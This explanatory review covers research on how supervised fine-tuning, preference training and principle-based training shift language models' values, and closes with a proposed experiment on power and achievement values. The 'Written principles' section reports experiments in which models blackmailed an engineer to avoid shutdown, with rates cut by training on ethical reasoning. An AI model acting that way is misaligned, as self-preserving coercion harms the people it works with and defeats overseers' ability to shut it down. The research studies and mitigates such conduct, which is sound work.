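Post-training often begins with *supervised fine-tuning*, in which a model learns from example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained four base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 3 families on one of two popular datasets, either WildChat, which contains real conversations with chatbots, or Alpaca, which contains computer-generated instructions and answers. At intervals during training, they asked the models 550 questions on 11 topics, such as immigration and abortion, and used GPT-4o to judge whether each answer supported, opposed or was neutral towards the topic.

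Training the smaller Llama model on WildChat or Alpaca changed its answers on immigration, though neither collection was meant to teach opinions. WildChat raised the probability of a neutral answer by .38, mostly in the first 9 per cent of training. Alpaca raised that probability by only .01 but raised the probability of support by .15. The collections differed in the same way, with 72 per cent of the relevant WildChat examples neutral and 67 per cent of those from Alpaca supportive.

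The same base model ended up with different opinions after training on different examples, which is good evidence that the examples caused the difference. The examples needn't reflect the public's opinions, though, and a model can get its opinions from another model. Bhatia and colleagues attribute WildChat's neutrality to GPT-3.5, which wrote the answers and tended to avoid taking sides.

#### Human preferences

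*Preference training*, which uses judgements about which of two answers is better, often comes next. Bhatia and colleagues found that it usually changed models' opinions little. The table shows how much three methods, each using a popular collection of these judgements, changed the probability of a supportive answer.

| Topic | PPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | +.05 | +.07 | +.11 |
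| Immigration | +.11 | +.02 | +.18 |
| Climate change | +.20 | +.01 | +.27 |

PPO trains a separate reward model, while DPO and SimPO learn directly from the pairs of answers. The researchers describe the changes as minimal, which seems too strong for climate change, because the increase of .27 is larger than the increase in support for immigration that Alpaca produced.

The researchers attribute the mostly small effects to the data, in which the preferred and rejected answers usually expressed similar opinions and differed more in style. When they created pairs with opposite opinions and marked the supportive answer as preferred, DPO raised support for immigration by .53. PPO still changed almost nothing, because their settings penalised it for moving far from the starting model.

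This may also explain why reward models keep the leanings of their base models. If people rarely have to choose between an answer that values success and one that values friendship, a model can't learn much about either from their judgements. The findings on preference training and on reward models are then more consistent than they first appear, because ordinary preference data leave existing leanings in place, whether those come from pretraining or from example answers.

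#### Small imbalances become larger

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured how closely a model follows the mixture of opinions in its post-training data. They took survey questions on which the majority answers of two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, differed. They built 11 sets of training examples in which the share matching the first group's answers rose from 0 to 100 per cent in ten-point steps.

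They trained three base models in five ways: on examples alone, or on examples followed by DPO, by a reinforcement learning method called GRPO, or by both in either order. Afterwards they calculated:

agreement = answers matching the first group ÷ answers matching either group

If 70 per cent of the examples match the first group and the model's agreement score is .90, the model has amplified the imbalance by .20. All five training methods amplified imbalances on questions that the data covered in different wording. When the models reasoned before answering, their agreement scores stayed much closer to the mixture in the data. On questions that the data didn't cover, the models' opinions shifted in the same direction but by less.

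Such amplification could help explain why chatbots rate power even lower than people do. A modest tendency to avoid power in the post-training data could become a strong one in the model. This is only a guess, because Liu and colleagues studied agreement with groups' opinions and didn't measure any of Schwartz's values.

Later stages of training did not always undo the effects of earlier ones. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced examples removed a preference for either party, but DPO on balanced data changed the preference little. A smaller model trained on a biased model's answers to school mathematics problems also acquired some of the bias, even though those answers contained no political opinions.

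#### Written principles

Developers can also train models on principles. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments at Anthropic with fictional scenarios that tempt a model to act unethically, such as by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Training on about 10,000 examples in which the model resisted a similar temptation reduced bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the example answers also discussed the ethical reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3 per cent.

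In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on stories about AI systems that behave well and on documents about Claude's constitution, which is Anthropic's description of how Claude should think and act. This reduced the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent. The improvement from such documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues think the original bad behaviour came largely from pretraining. Earlier safety training had consisted mostly of ordinary conversations, so in unfamiliar situations the model relied on what it had learned in pretraining to expect from an AI. In support, they found that Claude behaved worse when the scenario gave it another name.

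If they are right, a model's values could follow later training in familiar situations and the pretraining corpus elsewhere. A chatbot might reject power on a questionnaire but still favour it in a task its post-training didn't cover. However, the experiments counted harmful actions, so they don't show how the models ranked power or achievement.

#### Whether added values survive

*Helpfulness Hurts* (2026) comes closest to following a value through both stages of training. The researchers took a version of Llama 3.1 8B that had received extra training on synthetic text about compassion for animals, then trained it further either to be a helpful assistant or to write code. Training for helpfulness weakened the compassion, while training on code preserved it. This held for two datasets and two training methods, and the effect on compassion appeared in every language tested.

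A value learned from text can thus survive one kind of later training and fade under another. But adding text to a finished base model differs from changing its original training corpus, and compassion for animals is nearly the opposite of the power value.

### The deciding experiment

To find out what models' power and achievement rankings follow, researchers would have to change the text and the later training separately. The experiment could run as follows:

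1. Measure the value profile of an open corpus.
2. Make versions of the corpus with more or less text about power, and others with more or less about achievement.
3. Train several models from scratch on each version.
4. Measure how each base model ranks the values.
5. Give every base model the same post-training and measure the rankings again.
6. Repeat the post-training with other examples and other raters.

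The altered corpora should keep the same mixture of topics and page types. If researchers added power values by adding political news, they couldn't tell whether the models had learned about power or just about politics. The corpus that Wettig and colleagues labelled would suit this step.

There should also be separate versions with approving and critical text about power, each raising power's share of value mentions by the same amount. If models copy that share, the two versions should have the same effect. In experiments by Tice and colleagues, text about well-behaved AI had a far larger effect than the same amount of text about badly behaved AI, which suggests that the two versions' effects may differ.

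The values of base models are hard to measure. Liu and colleagues excluded their base models' answers from the analysis because the models chose the first option on at least 94.9 per cent of questions in every set. Researchers could instead compare the probabilities of words, as Christian and colleagues did, or have the models continue letters, news stories and blog posts and label the values in the text they produce. They should repeat the same tasks after post-training and add some that the post-training didn't cover.

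Researchers should also avoid telling the models which values to hold. Han, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, compared models' internal activity when they expressed one of Schwartz's ten values without instructions and when a prompt told them to. The two kinds of activity overlapped only partly, so a ranking from a model playing a character may be a poor guide to what it writes without such instructions.

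One figure could summarise how much of a change in the corpus reaches the model:

pass-through = ln (ratio of power's shares in the two models' texts) ÷ ln (ratio of power's shares in the two corpora)

A pass-through of 1 means that doubling power's share of the corpus also doubles its share of the model's writing, and a pass-through of 0 means that the corpus share has no effect. In this invented example, one corpus has twice as much text about power as the other.

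| Power's share of value mentions | Corpus | Base model | After post-training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary corpus | 6% | 5% | 2.0% |
| Corpus with more power | 12% | 8% | 2.2% |

The pass-through is ln (8 ÷ 5) ÷ ln 2 = .68 for the base models and ln (2.2 ÷ 2.0) ÷ ln 2 = .14 after post-training. The corpus clearly influenced the base models here, but post-training removed most of the difference.

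Post-training could also lower both shares without removing the difference between them. If they fell to 2.0 and 3.2 per cent, the pass-through would still be .68, although both models would mention power much less than before. A finished chatbot can therefore score low on power even if the corpus still influences it.

To test the influence of the population, researchers could train one model on the judgements of people who rate power and achievement highly in the 57-item questionnaire, and another on the judgements of people who rate them low. Both groups would judge the same pairs of answers. The two answers in each pair would have to express different values, since otherwise the judgements would teach the models little. If the models then ranked the values differently, this would show that the raters influenced the rankings. Researchers could also train a third model on the judgements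 of a representative sample, to see whether it ends up close to the population baseline.

A cheaper study could use OLMo, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI, whose training corpus is public. Xu and colleagues have already searched that corpus for political opinions. Researchers could measure the corpus's value profile and compare the rankings of an OLMo base model with those of its post-trained versions. This would show how post-training changed the rankings of power and achievement in one model family. Without altered corpora, though, the study could show only whether the base model's values resemble those in its training text.
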